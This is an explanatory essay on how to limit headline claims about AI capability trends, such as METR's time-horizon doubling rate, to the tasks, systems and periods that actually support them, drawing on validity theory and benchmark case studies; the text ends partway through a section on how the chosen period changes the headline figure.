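# How to scope a headline claim about AI capability trends to the tasks that support it

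## What a claim about an AI capability trend contains

An AI capability trend is a pattern in how well successive AI systems perform at something over several years. Researchers usually find one by giving many systems the same tasks, scoring the results and plotting each score against the system's release date. Companies, governments and newspapers then summarize the finding in a one-sentence headline claim. That claim is often much broader than the measurement. For example, a group might test a dozen systems on software tasks, and the headline claim might describe AI in general. Whether the evidence supports the broader claim depends on the claim's scope, meaning the systems, tasks, conditions and period it covers.

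### Basic terms

An AI model is a computer program that turns inputs, such as a written question, into outputs, such as an answer or code. An agent is a model that can also use tools, such as a web browser or a command line, and work through many steps towards a goal with little human help. The harness, which some researchers call a "scaffold", is the software that gives the model its tools and runs it on a task. A frontier model is one of the most capable models when it is released.

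A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which researchers use to compare systems. The tasks make up a task suite. It helps to think of the suite as a sample from a task distribution, which is the population of tasks the suite's makers want to describe, including how common each kind of task is. Similarly, twenty questions on a school exam stand in for a syllabus. You can't tell from the scores alone whether a suite of programming tasks represents the work of software engineers, all work done on a computer, or very little beyond the suite itself.

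The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the science with advisers from more than 30 countries, defines capabilities as the tasks or functions that something can perform, and how competently, in specific conditions. By that definition, a capability claim that mentions no tasks or conditions is incomplete.

To find a trend, researchers plot each model's result against its release date. If the results grow by the same factor each year, the points fall on a straight line on a logarithmic vertical axis, and the slope gives the doubling time. A quantity that doubles every D months grows by a factor of 2^(12/D) in a year, so doubling every seven months means growing by a factor of about 3.3 in one year and about 11 in two. Each point is a different model, so the line shows how newer models compare with older ones, not how any one model improves after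 release.

### The eight parts of a trend claim

The sentence "AI capability doubles every seven months" is based on work at METR (Model Evaluation & Threat Research), a non-profit that assesses AI systems and their risks. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) measured time horizons. An AI system's time horizon is how long humans take to complete the tasks that the system completes at a stated success rate. The paper includes eight things that the sentence leaves out.

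| Part of the claim | What Kwa and colleagues reported |
|---|---|
| Which systems | 12 frontier models released between 2019 and 2025 |
| Which tasks | 170 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, taking people from one second to 30 hours |
| What counts as success, and how often | Passing an automatic check, at a success rate of 50% |
| Which human reference group | Skilled professionals with about five years' experience on average, new to the project |
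| Which harness and budget | Agent software that METR chose, with about eight runs per task |
| Which period | Release dates from 2019 to early 2025 |
| Which statistic, with what error | A doubling time of 207 days, with a 95% confidence interval of 166 to 240 days |
| What the writer infers beyond the measurement | If the results generalize to real-world software tasks, AI systems will be able to automate many month-long ones within five years |

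The effect of leaving out part of a claim is easiest to see with the success rate. Bengio and colleagues cite results showing that the best systems succeed half the time on software tasks of just over two hours, but reach 80% only on tasks of about 25 minutes. The headline number changes by a factor of about five for the same systems. The Star's *How do you measure an AI boom?* (2026), a New York Times article, described the tasks as ones that an agent could "complete reliably", which few readers would take to mean half the time. An agent with a 50% success rate can still succeed or fail consistently on particular tasks. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, an agent built on OpenAI's GPT-5 always succeeded on around a third of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

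The measured length of a task depends on which humans are timed. When Kwa and colleagues timed people on code changes from METR's own projects, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained the code. A task that takes a newcomer ten hours can therefore take a maintainer two hours or less. METR advises reading its two-hour tasks as what a new hire or freelancer could finish in two hours.

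The harness and budget are less visible. METR's staff try each new model on a small practice set, choose a harness that suits it, and then run the full suite with limits on time and tokens (the fragments of text a model reads and writes). A model that runs out of tokens can fail a task it would otherwise have finished. METR also warns readers not to treat its list of systems as a complete record of the most capable models. After its May 2026 update, the page named three recent models, including GPT-5.5, that had no published time horizon.

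Leaving out the period that a doubling time covers causes clear errors. The Star gave a doubling time of roughly seven months for the whole series and three to four months for its recent part. In November 2026, Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) gave the "original plot" a four-month doubling time, although METR's 2025 announcement of that plot had put it at around seven months. Both rates come from real measurements, but without dates a reader cannot tell which models each one describes.

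The doubling time is also less certain than "every seven months" suggests. Its interval of 166 to 240 days corresponds to growth of 2.9 to 4.6 times a year. Figures for single models are much less certain than the slope. METR (2026), in a January note by one of the paper's main authors, cites a horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, with an interval from under two hours to over twenty. In a March post on modelling choices, METR (2026) ranked the task distribution as a larger source of uncertainty than any choice of analysis, because only about 230 tasks cover the range from one second to more than 20 hours.

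The last row of the table is a forecast that extrapolates both from the suite to real software work and from past dates to future ones. Kwa and colleagues state it as a conditional. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, accepts that the METR chart measures benchmark performance but objects to this kind of extrapolation. He argues from company data that extrapolations of the chart overstate what AI can do in real research.

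With the first seven parts restored, the sentence reads roughly as follows: Among frontier models released from 2019 to early 2025 and run with METR's choice of harness, the length of the tasks in METR's mostly software suite that a model could complete half the time, measured in the hours a skilled newcomer needs, doubled about every 207 days (95% confidence interval 166 to 240). That is too long for a headline, so some parts have to be left out, and some omissions distort the claim far more than others.

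### How a headline outruns its evidence

A headline claim can become too broad when it drops a qualifier, as METR's did at first. METR announced its result in March 2025 as *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, and wrote in the summary that the length of tasks AI agents can complete had been growing exponentially. The word "software" appeared in that summary only in the extrapolation. By the time Kwa and colleagues published the paper at NeurIPS, a machine learning conference, the title had become *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, which limited the claim to one field of work.

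A different METR result lost its qualifiers in the same way in November 2026. After reviewing internal data at Anthropic, METR estimated that the company was improving its models' capabilities on well-defined tasks at close to twice its earlier pace. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) kept "well-defined tasks" in the article but not in the headline, which reported only that the models were advancing at double the speed. 80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* opened under the line "AI is now building AI twice as fast", which omits both the company and the tasks.

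That line also shows the other way to overstate the evidence, by replacing the measured quantity with a broader one. METR estimated how fast models improve, which is different from "building AI". A simpler case is Coast FM's *AI is developing so fast it is becoming hard to measure* (2026), a Sky News story. It correctly describes METR's graph as an assessment of software development, but two paragraphs later it describes AI as "getting twice as good" roughly every seven months. Task length can double because it is measured in hours, but there is no agreed unit for how good an AI system is. METR's January note similarly explains that doubling the time horizon does not double the degree of automation, because the remaining failures will probably be more complex and take more human labour to fix.

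Careful writers also substitute difficulty for length. Bengio and colleagues keep the words "software benchmark tasks" but say the tasks' complexity is doubling, whereas Kwa and colleagues measured their length. The newsletter Understanding AI calculated that GPT-5 could complete tasks 5,400 times "harder" than GPT-2 could, by dividing a task length of three hours by one of two seconds. The quotation marks around "harder" are the newsletter's.

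Writers have a reasonable case for saying "capability" instead of "task length". Kwa and colleagues proposed the time horizon to express AI capability in human terms, and models succeeded less often on the tasks in their suite that took people longer, so length is some evidence of difficulty. But a writer who makes this substitution still needs a reason to think that capability grows in proportion to hours, and one who drops "software" from the claim needs results from other kinds of work. Further runs on the same suite will not provide either.

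### Scoped, hedged and vague claims

Writers who sense that a claim is too strong often add "may", as in "AI capability may be doubling every seven months." This expresses less confidence, but the claim still covers all AI capability, and the evidence still comes from software tasks.

A scoped claim states what it covers and can be made quite confidently. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported METR's newest results in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. The title states the trend without a "may", but limits it to capabilities that bear on AI research and development, so readers can see that the claim is not about medicine or housework.

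The claim "AI is improving in some areas" is almost certainly true, but it is vague. Almost no result could count against it, because it specifies neither the areas nor the rate. A reader learns more from a precise claim with a wide error bar, even though the vague claim can seem cautious.

A claim can contain both a scope and a hedge. In its text, 80,000 Hours limits the Anthropic finding to tasks "that we can easily measure", which is the scope, and adds that the true speed-up could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times, which is the hedge. This range expresses doubt about progress on measurable tasks and does not account for everything that METR could not measure.

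### Jagged capabilities

All this matters more because an AI's skill at one task is not a good guide to its skill at the next. We often can generalize this way about people. For example, an employer who learns that a programmer can spend eight hours speeding up trading software would assume she can also count the chairs in a photograph.

The check is worth making for AI systems because their capabilities are what researchers call "jagged", meaning that the systems are strong at some things people find hard and weak at some things people find easy. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026) credits the phrase "jagged technological frontier" to a 2023 field experiment by Dell'Acqua and colleagues, in which AI helped management consultants on some realistic tasks but made their work worse on others that looked similar. In early 2026, Bengio and colleagues contrasted gold-medal performance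 on International Mathematical Olympiad problems with trouble counting objects in an image and recovering from basic errors in long workflows. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) cites a 12% success rate for robots on real household tasks while scores on software benchmarks were rising rapidly.

AI capability is also uneven within single occupations. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* reports OpenAI's own figures on its research work for autumn 2026. Agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring the training of models, but only 25% of the time at writing the software that runs finished models. On a benchmark with nine monitoring tasks for every software task, the agents would average about 74%. With the proportions reversed, they would average about 30%, and either figure could accurately be called an average for "AI research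 tasks".

Readers tend to fill the gaps in a claim with what they know about people, and *Cognitive Dark Matter* (2026) argues that these intuitions are badly wrong for AI. Competent adults notice their weak spots and compensate for them, an ability the paper argues current models largely lack. Testing more models doesn't help much either. Kwa and colleagues found that different models tend to succeed and fail on the same tasks (an average correlation of about 0.73), so a suite that happens to be easy for one model will probably overstate the others' abilities too.

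Jaggedness counts directly against inferring the level of ability in one field from the level in another. It is a weaker objection to claims about rates of improvement, which could still be similar across fields. METR has found similar exponential trends in several domains with very different absolute levels of ability.

The tasks that make convenient benchmarks are a biased sample of these uneven capabilities. Developers train models by reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attempts and works best where a computer can check success automatically, as in coding and mathematics. Benchmark makers want automatic checking too. METR acknowledges in its January note that this makes it hard to build such tasks without somewhat overestimating real-world performance. According to Newsroom America's account of METR's November update, gains continued on checkable tasks, but METR's staff found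 none of the evaluations that models designed for them useful. METR also mostly builds tasks that current models cannot yet do, which pushes estimates in the other direction. The January note does not estimate the net effect.

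## Theory: what must hold for a result to extend beyond the tasks measured

Any conclusion that goes beyond the tasks in a test depends on an assumption about how other tasks relate to the tested ones, and headline writers rarely state that assumption. Schools and employers face the same problem when they use exam results to judge what people can do outside the exam. Psychologists and educational researchers have studied this problem for decades in validity theory, and several researchers have recently applied their work to AI benchmarks.

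### Measurements, assumptions and inferences

Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025), in *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, put the central idea in one line:

M(F) ∧ A → I

Drawing an inference from the benchmark results of a set of models requires some added assumptions. For example, a company might learn that a model fixes 70% of the bugs in a benchmark and infer that it would fix about 70% of the bugs in the company's own code. This inference assumes that the company's bugs are about as hard as the benchmark's. If they are much harder, the 70% is still an accurate measurement, but the conclusion is wrong. On this view, validity is a property of the conclusions drawn from a test, not of the test itself, so the same scores can be good evidence for one claim and poor evidence for another.

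Freiesleben and Zezulka split a broad conclusion into smaller inferences, each with its own conditions. Their paper deals mainly with benchmarks that test predictions, such as the label on a photograph, but they argue that the scheme can also guide tests of language models. Of these inferences, generalization, extrapolation and conceptualization matter most for capability trends.

Generalization extends a result to new tasks from the same source. Researchers use a model's average score on a benchmark to estimate its average over every task the source could produce. For the estimate to be sound, the test tasks must be independent of the models, which rules out training on them. The tasks must also be independent random draws from a single distribution, and there must be enough of them to keep sampling error small. If a model's true success rate is 50%, the 95% confidence interval extends about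 1 percentage point either way with 10,000 tasks, but about 7.5 points with 170, the size of the suite Kwa and colleagues used. Weaker conditions are sometimes enough, but the error bars can then be much wider.

Extrapolation extends the result to other benchmarks. A model's performance has to stay similar across related tasks and data sources, and its score under one scoring rule has to help predict its score under others. Researchers can check both by running the same models on other benchmarks. The range of benchmarks they need depends on the claim. A claim about fixing Python bugs needs results from other collections of Python bugs, while a claim about software engineering also needs results on design, code review and maintenance.

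Conceptualization connects a benchmark to the ability or kind of work it stands for. The tasks must capture what is essential to that ability or work, the data must represent the cases it includes, and the scoring rule must reflect what counts as doing it well. More test runs can't settle whether a benchmark meets these conditions, because that depends largely on what we mean by a phrase like "software engineering".

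Researchers disagree about how much theory is needed to extend a result beyond the tasks measured. Freiesleben (2026), in *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks*, wants researchers to map how an ability relates to other abilities and to simple tasks before they build a benchmark for it, because readers will expect an AI that "reasons" to have related abilities too, such as a good memory. He would start from theories of human cognition, though he accepts that reasoning may be structured differently in a language model. Reynolds (2026), in *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose*, argues that we can skip this mapping for many practical purposes. A law firm that wants to know whether an AI product can draft its memos can test the product on its own memos without deciding whether the model "reasons". We think Reynolds's approach is enough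 when a headline names a kind of work, but a headline about "intelligence" or "reasoning" needs something like Freiesleben's map.

In practice, Freiesleben and Zezulka recommend four steps, which they take from educational testing:

1. Define the intended inference, including its scope.
2. Specify the conditions under which it would be valid.
3. Gather evidence for and against each condition.
4. Constrain the inference to what the evidence supports, then go through the steps again.

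The last step matters most for headlines. A writer who finds a gap in the evidence may still have good support for a narrower claim.

### A worked case: ImageNet

ImageNet is a benchmark in which models sort photographs into 1,000 classes. Reported error rates on it fell from 28.2% to 3.57% between 2010 and 2015, and the field treated this as a measure of progress on image classification in general.

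Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, tested the most modest part of that inference by rebuilding the test set. They collected new photographs from the same website and roughly the same years, and had crowdworkers select them using the original instructions. Models scored about 11 to 14 percentage points lower on the 10,000 new images. The best model's accuracy fell from 82.9% to 72.2%, and that of AlexNet, the neural network that beat its rivals by a wide margin in 2012, fell from 56.5% to 44.0%. However, the ranking of the models hardly changed.

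The newest models' scores tended to drop slightly less than those of older models. If researchers had tuned their models to the old images over years of reuse, the newest models should have lost the most. Recht and colleagues think instead that their new images were a little harder. When they kept only the easiest candidate images, the models' scores returned almost exactly to their original level. A small difference in how people select photographs had therefore changed the scores by about as much as five years of research.

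Freiesleben and Zezulka combined this result with several others. In one study, 16 models kept nearly the same ranking on other image-classification tasks. The scoring rule looked weaker, because the ImageNet competition allowed five guesses per image and gave a model full credit for one correct label and four absurd ones. ImageNet also accepts only one label per image, although by one estimate about 20% of the images have more than one plausible label.

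They concluded that ImageNet error rates are a poor guide to error rates on image classification generally, but that ImageNet rankings are informative. This supports the claim that "models that do better on ImageNet tend to do better at classifying images", but not the claim that "the best models misclassify about 4% of images".

Model rankings don't always transfer from one set of tasks to another. Reynolds describes a study by Jung and colleagues that ranked language models by their answers to psychological questionnaires designed for people. The rankings did not match the models' behaviour on related tasks, and for sexism and racism they ran in the opposite direction. *Towards a Standard, Enterprise-Relevant Agentic AI Benchmark* (Roig, 2025) reports that newer Llama and Qwen models did not always beat their predecessors on business tasks such as querying a database. This is weaker evidence,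 because Roig's company, Kamiwaza AI, built the benchmark and tested mostly models it could run on its own servers. But if newer models don't reliably beat older ones on some tasks, a headline claiming an upward trend doesn't hold for those tasks.

### How task weights change a trend

Even where the ranking transfers, the size of the improvement may not. The average for OpenAI's research agents depended on the mix of tasks, and a trend can too. Suppose a suite contains two types of task, and a later model does better than an earlier one on both. The later model will rank higher whatever the mix, but if it improved more on one type, the average improvement will depend on how much of the suite is that type.

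| | Earlier model | Later model | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type A tasks | 20% | 60% | 40 points |
| Type B tasks | 10% | 20% | 10 points |
| Suite with 90% type A | 19% | 56% | 37 points |
| Suite with 30% type A | 13% | 32% | 19 points |

The later model scores 60% on type A tasks and 20% on type B tasks, so its score on a suite with 90% type A tasks is 0.9 × 60 + 0.1 × 20 = 56%. Both suites rank the later model higher, but one shows almost twice the improvement of the other. The gain is 40 points on type A tasks and 10 on type B tasks, so if w is the share of type A tasks, the overall gain is 40w + 10(1 − w), or 10 + 30w points. The makers of the suite can therefore get any gain between 10 and 40 points by choosing the mix, even if every measurement is correct. The gain is independent of the mix only when models improve equally on both types.

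A suite that changes over time can be even more misleading. If its makers raised the share of type A tasks from 30% to 90% between the two models, the score would rise 43 points, from 13% to 56%. That is more than the gain on either type of task.

Taking a plain average is also a choice of weights. Jo and Wilson (2026), in *Position*, point out that averaging over questions assumes that every question is equally informative about the ability. The weight of each kind of question then depends on how many were written, and these numbers can be very uneven. *Measurement Without Validity* (2026) cites an analysis that matched 194,955 benchmark questions to a list of model capabilities relevant to the EU's AI Act. Of the questions' relevant coverage, 61.6% went to the tendency to make things up, 31.2% to reliability, and none to self-replication or evading human oversight.

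The right weights depend on the claim. For a claim about a company's programming work, the weight for each type of task is its share of that work. A benchmark maker can't know these shares for every reader, but can publish results for each type of task so that readers can apply their own weights. Readers can't recover those results from an overall score. Reynolds gives an example from a study that added irrelevant text to benchmark questions. Across 32 comparisons, scores on individual questions typically moved by almost seven percentage points. The average score typically changed by less than one point, because most of the rises and falls cancelled out.

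### When a rate transfers although the level does not

A claim such as "doubles every seven months" gives a rate, which is more informative than a ranking but less informative than a level. We can state exactly when the same rate holds in a domain where AI systems are far weaker.

Let h_A(t) and h_B(t) be the time horizons of the best systems in domains A and B at time t. Taking logarithms to base 2 makes one unit equal to one doubling. Let g(t) be the gap between the domains, meaning the number of doublings by which B trails A:

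log₂ h_B(t) = log₂ h_A(t) − g(t)

On this scale the slope of each line is 1/D, where D is the doubling time. Taking the slope of both sides gives:

1/D_B = 1/D_A − g′(t)

g′(t) is the rate at which the gap changes. If the gap is constant, g′(t) is zero and the two doubling times are equal, however large the gap is. With a constant gap of five doublings, the horizon in domain B is always 1/32 of the horizon in A. If both double every seven months, B reaches each horizon length 35 months after A. A headline doubling time measured in A would then also hold in B, but a headline task length measured in A would overstate B's horizon by a factor of 32.

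If the gap changes, the doubling times differ. The table uses an assumed doubling time of seven months for the horizon in domain A, or about 1.7 doublings a year.

| Change in the gap each year | Doubling time in domain B |
|---|---|
| Shrinks by half a doubling | 5.4 months |
| Constant | 7 months |
| Grows by half a doubling | 9.9 months |
| Grows by one doubling | 16.8 months |

If the gap grew by about 1.7 doublings a year, systems would not improve in domain B at all.

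The gap between A and B should stay roughly constant if the same advances, such as larger models, help in both domains and B is harder by a fixed amount. It should grow if developers focus their training on A, perhaps because computers can check the answers there, and shrink if they later focus on B. METR found similar trends across domains, as we would expect if the gaps were roughly constant.

Comparing the domains on one date gives the size of the gap but doesn't show whether it is constant. Suppose researchers measure the gap twice, a year apart, and each measurement could be off by a factor of two in either direction. Their estimate of the change could be off by as much as two doublings, which is more than domain A improves in a year. They would need more precise measurements or several more years of them.

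Whether progress looks faster or slower on new tasks also depends on the unit. Recht and colleagues rebuilt a second image benchmark, CIFAR-10, and again found that models ranked similarly on the old and new images. Between an early method and the best neural network, accuracy rose from 85.6% to 98.4% on the old images (12.8 points) and from 73.1% to 95.5% on the new ones (22.4 points), so progress looks much faster on the new images. But the error rate fell by a factor of nine on the old images and only six on the new ones, so by that measure progress looks slower on the new images. A writer who extends a rate to new tasks should say whether it is in hours, percentage points or errors.

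### How benchmark makers choose their tasks

All of these conditions are easier to check if we know how the tasks were chosen for the suite. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks from papers at leading conferences between 2018 and 2024. For each benchmark, 29 experts recorded the definition of what it measured, how its tasks were chosen and scored, and how its claims were supported.

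Random sampling provides the most direct basis for generalization, but only 17.1% of the benchmarks selected any of their tasks by defining a set of possible tasks and drawing from it at random, and 7.0% relied on this alone. More than half (55.2%) did at least some targeted sampling, in which the makers define the range of tasks and then pick from it deliberately. Convenience sampling, which uses whatever data is easy to get, was the only method for 12.3%. The paper words its figure for any use of convenience sampling in two ways, so the share could be either 27% or about 39%.

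The makers of 42.6% of the benchmarks also reused data from earlier ones, which can bring in the quirks of the earlier source. Bean and colleagues give the example of a mathematics exam that doesn't allow calculators. Such an exam uses numbers that keep the arithmetic easy, so a high score is weak evidence of ability on problems with large numbers, which are harder for language models. Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks, and only 16.0% used statistical tests or estimates of uncertainty to compare results.

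These figures describe academic benchmarks up to 2024, and they don't show that any particular suite is unrepresentative. The main problem is that "new tasks from the same source" has no clear meaning when a benchmark's makers haven't defined the set of possible tasks. The safest reading of a score on such a benchmark is that it predicts performance on other tasks the same people would have picked in the same way.

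Raji, Bender and colleagues (2021) made an earlier and more sweeping criticism in *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark*. The title refers to a children's book in which a Muppet visits a museum that claims to contain everything in the world. It has rooms for carrots and for tall things, and a door marked "Everything Else" that leads outside. Raji and colleagues argue that calling a benchmark "general" is the same mistake. Their main examples are ImageNet and GLUE, a collection of language tasks that its makers presented as a test of general language understanding. We would expect a real test of general ability to use tasks chosen according to a theory of that ability, but Raji and colleagues found "samples of convenience" that depended on what was available to the developers. They object mainly to the label "general" and do not deny that such benchmarks are useful.

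We find the objection to arbitrary selection convincing, but the argument that a benchmark can't be general because it is finite and specific seems too strong. Every sample is finite, and pollsters can still describe a country from a few thousand interviews because they know how they chose the people. A convenience sample can also turn out to support a broader claim when somebody tests it, as the ImageNet rankings did. Without such a test, though, the word "general" in a benchmark's name is no evidence that its results extend beyond the tasks measured.

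Adding more tasks supports a broader claim less than it seems to. Reynolds explains why with a puzzle from the philosopher Nelson Goodman. Every emerald examined so far is green, but it is also "grue", which means green if examined before a certain future date and blue otherwise. Both descriptions fit the observations so far, so we can't use those observations to decide which one to extend. METR's data points likewise fit "AI capability is doubling", "software skill is doubling" and "skill at tasks that a computer can check is doubling". Results on more software tasks with automatic checks would fit all three equally well. To choose between them, researchers need tasks for which they predict different results, such as software work that only an expert can judge. A benchmark that covers many subjects has the same weakness if all its questions share a format, although correlations between models'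 scores on different benchmarks are some evidence for a broader claim.

### The trade-off between breadth and support

Narrow claims are safer because a broader claim depends on more conditions, each of which can fail. Suppose a headline about software work in general needs three conditions, each with an 80% chance of holding. If they are independent, the chance that all three hold is about 51%. If they aren't, it could be anywhere from 40% to 80%, since it can't exceed the probability of the least likely condition. Freiesleben and Zezulka say that more general inferences need stronger conditions and more extensive evidence.

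The steps also have to fit together. In Reynolds's hypothetical example, a model answers 90% of legal questions correctly when it gets the source texts, and lawyers catch 99% of the invented citations in drafts from a product that searches for its own sources. The reviewed memos can still be unreliable, because neither study measured what the product fails to find. If it overlooks an important case on 20% of requests, and nothing in the draft reveals this, a fifth of the final memos are defective even though both figures are right. A headline that combines a trend in task length with a separate study of how companies use AI can fail in the same way.

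A claim can also be too narrow. "These models got these scores on these tasks" is almost certain to be true, but it is of little use to someone deciding what to expect from AI at work. Broad claims are also easier to test, an argument usually associated with the philosopher Karl Popper. They rule out more, so there are more ways to find out that they are wrong. If someone claims that task length doubles every seven months in every field, one well-measured field with a clearly different rate refutes the claim, whereas only results on METR's suite could refute the same claim about that suite.

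Freiesleben and Zezulka's second case shows the benefit of making a broad claim that others can test. In the Fragile Families Challenge, a 2017 competition, researchers submitted 160 models to predict how teenagers' lives would turn out, using survey data on their families. On a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than guessing the average, the best scores were 0.23 for material hardship and 0.03 for layoffs. These results led some researchers to ask whether life outcomes are inherently unpredictable. Other studies provided evidence against that very broad claim, including one that reached 0.53 for the hourly wages of people in their forties. Freiesleben and Zezulka settle on the narrower claim that predictions from the data typically available are likely to be poor, especially for young people in marginalized groups.

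Breadth makes a claim easier to refute only if the claim is precise. The claim that time horizons double every five to nine months in every field where researchers have timed human experts is very broad, but a single such field with a doubling time outside that range would refute it.

A report can get the benefits of both claims by stating the narrow one as its finding and the broad one as a conjecture with conditions. Reynolds's procedure for documenting evaluations supports this approach. He asks evaluators to write down a claim that observations could contradict, list the differences that might defeat it, and decide in advance which results would count for and against it. Afterwards they mark the claim as supported, defeated or unresolved. For METR's trend, the finding would be the doubling time on its suite. The conjecture might be that the time horizon on everyday software work has the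 same doubling time, provided that the gap between the suite and everyday work stays constant. Precise measurements of both time horizons over several years could refute the conjecture.

We think this is usually the best approach, but the word "conjecture" is as easy to drop from a news report as "software" was. The label can also be too cautious. Several successful tests on other image benchmarks supported the claim that ImageNet rankings carry over, so calling it a conjecture after those tests would have understated the evidence.

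People who publish a conjecture often can't test it. METR can add tasks to its suite, but the records of everyday software work belong to the companies that do it. Reynolds therefore asks evaluators to name who could supply the evidence for each condition. If nobody could, he regards that as a defect in the argument for the claim.

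## A trend measured on one task suite

METR calculated its doubling time by assembling tasks, timing people on them, estimating each model's time horizon from its successes and failures, and fitting a line through the horizons. Each step involved choices that limit what a headline can claim, and METR has published enough detail for outsiders to check most of those choices.

### The tasks and the human times

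Kwa and colleagues combined three collections of tasks. They wrote the shortest tasks, SWAA (Software Atomic Actions), for this study. The other two collections, HCAST (Human-Calibrated Autonomy Software Tasks) and RE-Bench (Research Engineering Bench), are separate METR benchmarks.

| Collection | Tasks | Human time | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWAA | 66 | 1 to 30 seconds | Pick the file most likely to contain a password |
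| HCAST | 97 | About 1 minute to 30 hours | Write a 20-line script to process a small table of data |
| RE-Bench | 7 | At least 8 hours | Repair a language model with scrambled embeddings (the numbers that represent words) |

The examples come from AXRP's *David Rein on METR Time Horizons* (2026), a podcast interview with one of the paper's co-authors. Rein also describes a harder security task: breaking a modified version of MD5, an old algorithm, by finding two inputs that produce the same output. The solver has to know the published attacks and adapt them.

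The "software tasks" in this suite are self-contained jobs that one person can do at a computer from written instructions, without working with other people, and that a program can mark. METR chose software deliberately rather than by sampling from all kinds of work. Rein says it did so because software skills matter most for the risks METR studies, because AI developers concentrate on them, and because the results are easy to check. He accepts that developers' focus on software could make AI look better than it is in other fields, but thinks their methods may turn out to work there too.

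To time the tasks, METR paid professionals to attempt them as quickly as possible, usually with the same instructions and tools as the AI agents. The human time for a task is the geometric mean of the successful attempts, which limits the influence of one very slow person. If two people take one hour and four hours, the geometric mean is two hours, while the ordinary average is two and a half. For some tasks, METR had no reliable timings and used estimates.

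AXRP's host, Daniel Filan, raised a problem with using time as a measure of difficulty. Multiplying two-digit numbers by hand and solving a simple differential equation each take a couple of minutes if you know how, but far fewer people can solve the equation. Rein replied that METR wants to set expertise aside and measure something closer to the number of steps a task needs. AI systems can already answer questions that stump most people, yet they have often failed at long, ordinary jobs. This is a good reason to measure length, but it also means that time horizon is not a general measure of the difficulty of problems an AI can solve.

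### From successes and failures to a doubling time

METR ran each model about eight times on each task. It then fitted a curve that predicts the model's chance of success from the human time:

p = σ(β(log h − log t))

- p is the predicted probability that the model completes the task.
- t is the human time for the task.
- h is the model's 50% time horizon.
- β measures how steeply the model's success rate falls as tasks get longer.
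- log is the logarithm, here to base 2, so log h − log t is the number of doublings between the task's length and the horizon.
- σ is the logistic function, σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)), which turns any number into a probability.

The fit uses the human times and the results of the runs to find the best-matching h and β for each model. When a task is as long as the horizon, log h − log t is zero, so the predicted chance of success is σ(0), or 50%. Suppose a model has a horizon of two hours and a β of 0.6. A 30-minute task is two doublings shorter than the horizon, so the predicted chance is σ(0.6 × 2), or about 77%. For an eight-hour task it is σ(−1.2), or about 23%. The curve predicts this 23% for every eight-hour task, although real success rates vary from task to task, as GPT-5's did.

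The last step is to fit a straight line to log h against release date. If the slope is b doublings per day, the doubling time is 1/b. The paper's estimate for frontier models from 2019 to early 2025 was 207 days. When METR included models up to November 2025, the estimate was 196 days, with a 95% confidence interval of 162 to 223.

### Why the slope is better known than any one horizon

Like a constant gap between two domains, an error that affects all models equally doesn't change the doubling time. If METR's contractors took twice as long as they should have on every task, every horizon would be twice its true length, but the doubling time would stay the same.

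An error in a single horizon changes the slope only a little when the line covers many doublings. In a January 2026 note for METR, Thomas Kwa, one of the paper's two lead authors, says it hardly matters whether GPT-2's horizon was half a second or three seconds. We can check this roughly with two models. GPT-2 came out in February 2019, and OpenAI's o3, with a horizon of around 110 minutes, came out in April 2025. If GPT-2's horizon was three seconds, the horizon doubled 11.1 times in those 74 months, or once every 6.7 months. If it was half a second, the horizon doubled 13.7 times, or once every 5.4 months. The sixfold difference in GPT-2's horizon therefore changes the doubling time by about a fifth.

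The time horizon of a single model is much less certain than the long-run rate of growth. Kwa says the error bars on individual horizons have usually been about a factor of two in each direction, and wider for the newest models. He doesn't know whether the true horizon of Claude Opus 4.5 is 3.5 hours or 6.5, and he sees little point in asking whether a new model is 10% or 20% above the previous best. A headline about the long-run rate therefore has better support than one saying that a new model "can do five-hour tasks".

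### What the error bars cover

METR calculates its intervals by bootstrapping, which means repeating the analysis on many random resamples of the data. For each resample, it draws task families, which are groups of similar tasks such as looking up facts on Wikipedia. It draws them with replacement, so some families appear more than once and others not at all. It then draws tasks within each family and runs within each task, and refits the curves and the line. The 95% interval contains the middle 95% of the resulting doubling times.

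This procedure estimates how much the result would change if METR built another suite in the same way. It can't estimate the result for other kinds of task, such as negotiation or construction work, because every resample consists of the same software tasks in different proportions.

The bootstrap also leaves the human times fixed. Kwa and colleagues tested these separately by multiplying each one by a random factor, based on how much people's times varied, and found that their forecast barely changed. But random errors tend to cancel out, so the test doesn't cover a consistent error, such as overestimating the times for all the long tasks.

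The paper's 95% interval for the doubling time is 166 to 240 days, or about 1.5 to 2.2 doublings a year. In its March 2025 announcement, METR gave a much wider range, saying it was fairly confident of one to four doublings a year, or a doubling time of 3 to 12 months. A writer who quotes only one range for progress on software tasks of this kind should use the wider one.

### How the period changes the headline

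In January 2026 METR released an expanded suite called Time Horizon 1.1. METR revised 53 tasks, removed 15 and added 73 from HCAST, which brought the total to 228. The number of tasks that take people eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31. METR then calculated the doubling time for different periods.

| Models released since | Doubling time, original suite | Doubling time, expanded suite | Yearly growth, expanded suite |
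|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 196 days | about 196 days | 3.6 times |
| 2023 | 165 days | 131 days | 6.9 times |
| 2024 | 109 days | 89 days | 17 times |

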